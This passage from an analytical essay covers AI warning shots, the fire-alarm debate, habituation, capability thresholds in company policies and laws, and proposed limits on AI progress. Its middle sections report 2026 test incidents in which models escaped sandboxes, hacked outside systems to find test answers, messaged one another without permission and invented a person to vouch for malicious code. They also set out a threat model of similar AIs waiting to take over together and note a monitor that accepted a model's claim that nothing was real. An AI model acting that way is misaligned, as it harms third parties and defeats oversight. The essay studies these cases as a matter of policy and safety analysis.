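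Many purposes have a sensible scale because people care about a quantity they can measure. A hospital can count harmful errors per thousand prescriptions, and a bank can count successful break-ins. If break-ins double in a month, plotting them on a different scale doesn't reduce the harm to the bank.

### The model, the measure or the forecaster?

"This ability appeared suddenly" can mean that something changed abruptly inside the model. The retrieval problem that needs a minimum number of layers and the attention patterns that form between two saved versions support such a claim. Baherwani and colleagues' models trained for 143,000 steps, with saved versions 1,000 steps apart for most of training. In a three-month run, 1,000 steps would take about 15 hours.

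Safety researchers worry most about this kind of jump. The forum post *takes on takeoff* distinguishes it from a case in which a model does more of what it was already doing until its behaviour crosses some critical level. In that case, the model's behaviour might change just as much, but some safeguards could still hold because its inner workings would be largely the same.

The jump in whole-answer arithmetic scores came mostly from the way answers were scored, since accuracy per digit had been improving all along. The jump could still matter to users, because a sum with four correct digits out of five is wrong. Claims that progress is smooth or accelerating also depend partly on the scale used to measure it.

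Whether an ability was predicted is a separate question from whether it appeared suddenly. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later succeeded with a broadly similar design and roughly eight times as much training computation. GPT-3's developers had misjudged what scale could do, and they would have been wrong whether the ability appeared suddenly or over several generations of models. By contrast, induction in Howe's experiments appeared abruptly at about the time he had predicted.

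## Will there be a warning, and would it be heeded?

Howe's alarm worked because he knew which change comes before induction and had chosen the trigger in advance. People who want a warning about AI as a whole rarely have either advantage. Many rely on a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that reveals a danger in time to act on it.

How many warning shots to expect depends on how AI improves. If ability jumps, the last AI before the jump may be too weak to do anything alarming, and the first one after it too strong to stop. If ability rises gradually, AI should attempt each dangerous act clumsily before it can do it well, perhaps many times. But each attempt will be only slightly more serious than the last, so it may seem normal by the time it happens. Steady progress can also have sudden effects, as when a rising river floods a town only once it tops the levee. In that case, people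 can watch AI's ability grow for years without seeing any smaller effects that would warn them.

### Waiting for the fire alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that there will never be a signal that shows everyone at once that it is time to act. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even once the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke.

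Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so everyone acts calm while checking whether others are worried, and sees only calm faces. Many fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it gets people out because it makes leaving socially acceptable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that signs of approaching AGI will always be ambiguous because people can explain each one away. Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue showed partly that computers had improved and partly that chess took less general intelligence than people had assumed. Experts may not realize that AGI is close either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

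Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had worked out a forecast. In a survey he cites, one group of AI researchers estimated an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked about automating every occupation, said 121 years. A commenter suggested that the gap arose because the second group had first estimated dates for automating several particular jobs, which may have pushed their final date back. On either explanation, the answers depended too much on the wording or order of the questions.

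Grace (2021) agreed that embarrassment makes people too slow to act, but she denied that they are waiting for an alarm or need one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even while a fire alarm rang. More often, she wrote, someone says they smell something, someone else gets up to look, and concern builds from there.

Grace saw the same pattern in larger dangers. A few scientists were worried about damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, which seems to have prompted national bans on the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, spread from a handful of biologists to a conference at Asilomar in California, though other scientists opposed them throughout. She knew of no single event in either case that had made caution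 respectable.

She also pointed out that people build fire alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the alarm rings partly because someone wrote the rule long before, when writing it didn't make them look scared, and someone with authority enforces it. People could do the same for AI by agreeing in advance on a trigger and a response.

Events since the two essays favour Grace's view of how much embarrassment stops people from voicing concern about AI. Christiano opened a public lecture in 2026 by warning of an AI takeover within three years, though no single event had made such talk acceptable. Yudkowsky could reply that he expected people to talk this way only when the end was very near, and that it now is. Neither essay settles whether concern that builds gradually will build fast enough. Ozone loss took decades, but the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling every few months.

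### Could similar AIs all stay quiet?

Gradual progress in AI gives a warning only if some AI does something alarming before it is capable enough to get away with it. Some safety researchers think this might not happen, even without a sudden jump in capability, because the AIs may be too alike. If most AIs in use are copies of one model, or if developers used one generation to build the next, they may share the same hidden aims. Each could then wait, expecting the others to wait too, until together they could do something nobody could undo.

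AI could improve smoothly at taking control, deceiving people, and judging whether an attempt to take control would succeed. If it gets good at deception and judgment first, it won't make failed attempts, so the first attempt anyone sees will probably succeed.

Critics accept that a sudden jump in capability would remove warnings, but they doubt that similarity between AIs would. Similar models may end up with different aims because developers train them further for different jobs. An AI that deceives people may be bad at hiding it, and a developer may catch an early one lying about something much less serious than a takeover. An AI whose developer is about to replace it might attempt a takeover despite poor odds because it won't get a better chance. Researchers could also expose bad aims in the laboratory before any harm occurs.

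Part of this dispute was over what counts as a warning. The critics counted anything that could convince experts, including deception that a developer catches during training. Their opponents meant events that kill someone or cost millions of dollars, because they doubted that anything milder would move people who had ignored the evidence so far. Both sides could be right, since gradual progress may give specialists plenty of evidence but produce few events that anyone else notices.

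### What a warning has to do

In 2026, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out eight conditions that a warning would have to meet. They want developers to immediately stop building more capable general AI. They count a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action against the danger of superintelligence.

To work as a warning, an event has to be likely to happen, and early enough to leave room for a response. It has to be visceral, and sudden enough that people feel it at the same moment. It must be unexpected, since people who had already allowed for it would have no reason to change their minds. People must attribute it to AI, and it must cause a backlash against AI development rather than a rush to buy more AI for protection. Finally, somebody must have a workable response ready, because governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever has already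 been proposed.

Most of the events people imagine fail at least one condition. An AI-designed pandemic would be visceral, but people might never learn that AI had helped, just as they still don't know how Covid began. A striking success for military AI would make rival governments want more of it. A cyberattack that stopped fuel or water supplies would get attention. When hackers forced the Colonial Pipeline to shut in 2021, American drivers queued for petrol, and the attack made a bigger impression than the more sophisticated one that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015. But people have expected AI-assisted attacks for years, and the most likely reaction would be to use AI for defence. MIRI's researchers conclude that there may never be a warning that leads to an adequate response, so people shouldn't wait for one.

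When progress is gradual, suddenness is the hardest condition for a warning to meet. Drones were dropping tear gas by 2018, robots have since joined infantry assaults in Ukraine, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Each step might have shocked people a decade earlier, but none caused worldwide alarm.

Two of the other conditions are also hard to meet together. Harm tends to grow with AI ability, so the events that people would feel most come late, when less time remains to respond.

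If each of the eight conditions independently had an 80 percent chance of being met, a single event would meet all eight only 17 percent of the time. But gradual progress could provide many events, and with five of them, the chance that at least one would meet all eight is about 60 percent. The true figure could be much lower, because each event makes the next one less surprising.

Others think a high-profile warning is likely enough to be worth preparing for. Developers retrain and replace models often, so an AI with aims of its own may have to act before it is ready. Because AI abilities are uneven, an AI could be skilled enough to attempt something dramatic but still misjudge its chances. Progress might also stall short of superintelligence, which would leave more time for small-scale failures.

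Governments find it hard to regulate a danger nobody has seen, and much easier to respond to a failure they can point to. They may still respond badly, so there is a good case for planning the response beforehand, when people are calmer and have less at stake. This is close to Grace's point about building the alarm. It also fits most of what MIRI's researchers say, since they too want a response ready, but they object to treating a future failure as a reason to delay.

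### Getting used to it

A study of posts about the weather suggests that people can quickly stop noticing a gradual change. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week of the year, it compared the number of posts about the weather with recent temperatures and with the average temperature for 1981 to 1990.

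People commented more on the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but this soon wore off. After a county had the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer remarked on it. Moore and colleagues estimated that people judge the temperature against the weather of two to eight years ago, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

People had got used to the weather, but it still bothered them. Their posts about other subjects became gloomier in extreme temperatures, even after five to ten years of exposure.

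A moving baseline can hide any amount of steady change. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05 degrees a year and people compare it with the average from two to eight years earlier. That average matches the temperature five years ago, so the present always seems 0.25 degrees warmer than normal, even after 50 years, when the temperature has risen by 2.5 degrees. Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to a scenario with high emissions and found that the United States would seem only slightly warmer than normal throughout this century, and cooler than normal in about a quarter of years.

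Steady progress in AI could go unnoticed in the same way. Exponential growth is proportionally the same every year, so people who compare each model with last year's would notice only a change in the growth rate.

The study measured what people mentioned, not what they believed or would do. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study didn't show any effect on views about climate change, which also depend on other things, including people's politics. Someone can stop remarking on each new AI model and still want the government to regulate AI.

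### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. Agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately also found ways to leave one another messages and share discoveries. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented", though it expected such incidents to become more common. A day earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described pausing another unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub.

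The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The models could reach those systems without escaping the test environment, because someone had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The fourth case dated from January, so a possible warning had gone unread in the company's files for about seven months.

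The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the incident described earlier, in which an agent invented a person to vouch for its malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

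On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks carried out by people using AI, CyberScoop reported. It considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack.

The table gives a rough judgment of how these events fare on MIRI's conditions. It leaves out likelihood, because all of them happened.

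| Condition | AISI's test | OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests | Autumn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral | Hardly, with no known harm | Hardly, except for the companies involved | Mainly for the victims |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes for the public, less so for the companies | No, they rose over months |
| Unexpected | Partly | Partly | No |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | Yes | Often hard to tell |
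| Backlash against AI development | Limited | Some | Little, as most advice was about security |
| Response ready | For safer testing | For safer testing | For better security |

AISI hadn't anticipated behaviour as severe as that seen in the summer's incidents, but Anthropic had described milder forms of it in earlier reports on its models. Anthropic concluded that the new cases were worse but not a new kind of failure.

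In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was. Poor communication may explain that just as well as habituation. AISI's case looks more like habituation, because it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

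As Yudkowsky would have predicted, people could argue about what the incidents meant. Anthropic first treated its own cases as mainly operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. AISI said in August that it couldn't tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, and published its follow-up analysis of why the model had attempted the attack only on 23 October. In both cases, the fuller analysis came well after the first headlines.

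OpenAI's incident is also relevant to the dispute about similar AIs. Agents running on the same model cooperated without permission, which supports the pessimists. But they also got in one another's way and set off security alerts, as the critics would expect of early systems.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and tightened its isolation and monitoring. OpenAI said it was responding both to the incident and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so it might have made some of these changes anyway.

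Anthropic's changes are easier to misread because some of them came before the July disclosures. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after the incidents the company paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, paused some riskier training for several weeks, and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. But its biggest security effort began in April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Also in April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to fix faults that rewarded cheating. By June, the company's security was already much better than a year earlier, and the July disclosures couldn't have caused that improvement.

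The repairs are the clearest effects of the incident. AISI is restricting internet access and adding live monitoring because the lack of these safeguards let the incident happen. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that a task can be solved, because models facing an impossible task are more likely to look for forbidden ways around it.

These changes make testing safer but do little to slow the development of more capable AI. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its tests and most of the paused training. It called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, wanted "broad access to AI for every defender", and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models. Giving defenders such access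 may be good security policy, but it is also the turn towards defence that MIRI's researchers expected to weaken any backlash.

There was some pressure to go further. Many Anthropic employees and some senior leaders signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry were pressing OpenAI to explain what had happened. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the companies' disclosures had "rattled policymakers" and raised questions about who would be liable.

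Official action came more slowly. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, questions that suggest a fairly direct link to the July incidents. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

The effect on public opinion is much less clear. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. The poll came after the incidents, but it doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind. Pollsters would also need answers to the same question from before July, and a way to separate the effect of the incidents from that of worries about jobs and electricity bills.

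To test whether its new monitors would catch the next case, Anthropic ran them on the records of its own incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because they accepted the model's claim that nothing around it was real.

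## Laws and company rules that take effect at a threshold

A monitor that flags a dangerous act helps only if somebody has already decided how to respond. Rules with thresholds make that decision early by specifying a trigger, a duty and the people responsible before anyone knows which model will cross the threshold and before a finished product is ready for release.

A threshold rule, like a speed limit, can be useful even if nothing changes suddenly at the threshold. Without one, a company's safety staff would have to argue about danger before every launch with colleagues who have customers waiting. But any threshold will be wrong in some cases. It may let through a dangerous model just below it or burden a harmless one just above it.

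### If a model can do this, the company must do that

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI policy research centre GovAI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers use these frameworks to name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. To test for it, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed.

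The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It adds earlier alert thresholds, so that testers should notice when a model is approaching one of these levels.

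All three companies have drawn lines for AI that speeds up AI research, but in different places.

| Framework | Where the line is | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
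| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Stronger security and a review of the case for safety |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of progress | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and delays in some circumstances |

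If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, Anthropic is at or near the threshold in its own rules. OpenAI's rules require a halt at a fivefold speed-up, so a company improving at the same pace under those rules would still be far from having to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, defines a doubling in the pace of AI progress by the progress made, not by how productive researchers feel. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms normally make AI training nine times as effective each year. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the pace has doubled if that gain takes only one year.

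Crossing this threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if its safeguards are weaker than those of all the relevant competitors and those competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, though Anthropic says it may pause anyway.

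### When Anthropic couldn't rule it out

An older edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company could deploy a model with ordinary ASL-2 safeguards if the model's abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. A model past a threshold needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and a further assessment.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. In one trial described in the model's system card, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 25 percent using the internet alone and 63 percent with Claude's help, each with a margin of 13 points either way. Taken at face value, those margins mean Claude might have improved scores by a factor of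 1.3 to 6.3.

The stricter level added classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) later judged that these safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost and that the policy had pushed the company to build them. OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, as a precaution.

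Anthropic did not keep the fixed levels. By March 2025 it had already given up a promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. It explained in the policy's change log that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In February 2026 it reported in its policy updates that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, a difficulty it acknowledged when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it.

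Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new version still uses ASLs to describe the company's current safeguards, but no longer lists fixed controls for each future level. Under the new policy, developers should instead make a strong argument, by whatever means, that the risk is low. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

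The thresholds have continued to change since then. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in April and revised it again in July to address a case where AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it down equally. It decided that this case would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement. Anthropic concedes in the change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

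A critic could say that Anthropic loosened its rules just as they were about to constrain it. GovAI's reviewers think it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, though they say the effect depends on how Anthropic and its competitors behave. I think both points have some merit. The 2025 threshold changed what Anthropic did when the burden was modest. But Anthropic gave up the commitments that might have forced it to stop while its rivals continued, which is when a binding rule would have mattered most.

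### How a noisy test turns a line into a band

Suppose experts agree that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete half of a certain set of tasks, and a developer tests it on 100 of them. Near that threshold, chance alone can move the score about 10 points either way. A developer who acts as soon as the test can't rule out danger will act at a score of about 40, while one who waits for proof will act at about 60. If scores rise by 20 points a year, the two will act a year apart, even though they seem to follow the same rule.

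Testing 400 tasks instead would halve the band, but it wouldn't show whether the model becomes dangerous at the point where it can complete half the tasks. Anthropic calls this position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Laboratory studies could provide more evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

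Anthropic's original policy called for a safety margin, with tests that would give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below a dangerous level. After a year, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, and that its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. A sixfold increase takes about nine months at the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that Epoch AI measured.

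The burden of proof matters as much as where the threshold is set. In 2025, Anthropic required safety to be shown, rather than danger, and so took precautions early. But a company can act on its own doubts more easily than it can persuade others to act on them. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince competitors and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made a weak case.

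### Counting operations instead

Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by counting the operations used in training. A developer can estimate the number before training starts from the size of the model and the amount of data, usually by assuming six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

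The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold than California does. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable.

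California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their developers must publish information about each new model before releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, but the law lets each company set that capability threshold itself.

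Each year, developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. If algorithms continue to become about three times as efficient annually, training that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in just over two years. Models below the threshold will then be as capable as those now above it. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers will also cross the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. The rule can then cover models that are safe by the standards of the time and miss some that would have worried the people who wrote it.

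Developers have also found other ways to use computation. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text, to reinforcement learning on existing models. California's count includes that extra training. Neither law counts the computation a model uses while answering, but on one mathematics competition, giving reasoning models about 100 times as much of it per answer raised scores from roughly 20 to 80 percent. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

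I think compute thresholds still work reasonably well as a first filter. They spare small developers from expensive tests and make it hard for a company to claim later that it didn't know it was covered. But they measure danger poorly and need regular revision. EU law lets the Commission change its threshold, and SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

### The contract that depended on AGI

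OpenAI and Microsoft tried to use AGI as a threshold. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI kept the right to exclude AGI from the technology it licensed, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This was meant to keep the most powerful technology out of any one investor's control. But it also let a few people end a valuable licence by declaring that AGI had arrived, though nobody could define it precisely. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI once it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits can at least be counted, although they measure commercial success rather than intelligence.

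In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement. A panel of independent experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include models made after AGI. The deal reduced the power of OpenAI's board and the stakes of the decision, but it didn't set criteria for the experts to use.

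The companies amended the contract again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 regardless of technological progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. AGI no longer has its main financial role in the deal. The companies chose to rely on dates and sums of money instead, even though they had excellent lawyers and a strong interest in getting the definition right.

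### Ten players and a danger point

An exact threshold can help people cooperate, provided that crossing it really does cause harm. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012) with a game played by groups of ten students in Germany.

Each player had €20 set aside and another €11 to spend on chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could suggest a group target and pledge an amount before buying, but the pledges were not binding.

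The group could reach 150 if each player bought 15 chips for a total of €6. Once the other nine had bought their share, the last player would save at most €6 by holding back but lose €15, so everyone had a selfish reason to keep the agreement. Most groups reached the target. They did about as well when the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20.

In another version, the players knew only that the danger point lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each additional €1 chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to its buyer. The chip also paid its buyer back 5 cents, for a total of 20 cents. Although the chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole, each player did better by leaving the purchase to others. Contributions collapsed to an average of fewer than 100 chips per group, which made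 disaster all but certain.

By the same arithmetic, a warning must narrow the range to less than about 16 chips before an extra €1 chip pays for itself. Halving the range from 100 chips to 50 would raise the buyer's return from 20 cents to 35, still far below the chip's price. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Groups often avoided the disaster when the uncertainty was below a dividing line, but almost never did when it was above.

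If AI is similar, moderately better tests might do little to help companies cooperate until the tests become very good. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether AI has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate talks.

No player in the game could profit from causing the disaster, whereas an AI company that goes further than its rivals may earn billions before anything goes wrong, which makes cooperation harder. The players also all knew that a danger point existed, while many people dispute that one exists for AI. But the students played only once and had no way to punish anyone. A handful of AI companies deal with one another year after year, and governments can fine them.

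Governments could also set a clear legal threshold even when no one knows exactly where the danger begins. If the penalty for crossing it reliably exceeded the gain, companies would have a reason to stay below it, wherever the real danger lay. But inspectors would have to be able to tell when a company had crossed it, so a law based on a noisy test would bring back much of the uncertainty.

### Limiting the speed

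A government could limit how fast AI capabilities grow even if nobody knows where the danger starts. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes three proposals from members of the US Congress. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on the growth of capabilities and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three, none of which has become law, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

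A legal speed limit on AI progress can make a large difference when that progress is exponential. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours, and people want to be ready before it reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That would take 7.4 doublings, or a little over two years at METR's latest rate of one every 3.6 months. If the law allowed only one doubling a year, it would take more than seven years. The extra time would help wherever the danger was, so nobody would have to know whether 2,000 hours was the right point to worry about.

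A regulator that limited the speed of AI progress would have to choose how to measure it, and growth that looks steady on one scale can look explosive on another. The regulator would have to decide whether the limit covered models a company uses only internally. Developers may not know how capable a model will be until training is over, so the regulator might have to limit inputs such as computation in advance and correct for surprises afterwards. A speed limit also wouldn't require anyone to stop, so if safety research made no progress, AI would reach the same point in seven years instead of two.

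Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. At the current pace, time horizons would double five times in that period, making them 32 times as long.

### OpenAI's moving limit

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a series of common limits for AI companies, based partly on log-perplexity, the average loss per token described earlier. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until people had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

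Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, measured on an internal collection of computer code. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, lists several of them. The last column of the table converts them into the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
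|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% |
| Where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

OpenAI saw important new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the figure fell below 0.8, and breakthroughs on open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that range is an estimate, not a proposed limit. Yudkowsky pointed out in response that nobody had forecast which abilities would appear at which values. A company can therefore use the measure to see that a model has moved beyond the range of earlier ones, but not to predict which new abilities it will have.

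Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people have to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to themselves, and they want companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

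That criticism seems too harsh on the idea, if not on the present text. The limits don't have to coincide with any real change in AI, because their purpose is to make a company stop and show that it is ready to continue. A slightly misplaced limit can still do this, as long as it comes before the danger and somebody other than the company can judge the evidence. OpenAI hasn't yet proposed who would judge it.

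### Is perplexity the right measure?

One problem with Pachocki's proposal is that companies divide text into tokens differently. On the day the proposal appeared, the AI policy researcher David Manheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, and the second seems to have passed a limit that the first is far from reaching. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but the companies would also have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

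Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and is keen to work on shared measures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss measures only pretraining. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, at 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

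OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity of the company's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. Perplexity would not have shown the bend in the ECI that came with reasoning models. It has been falling again since GPT-5.3, so it may be more informative now.

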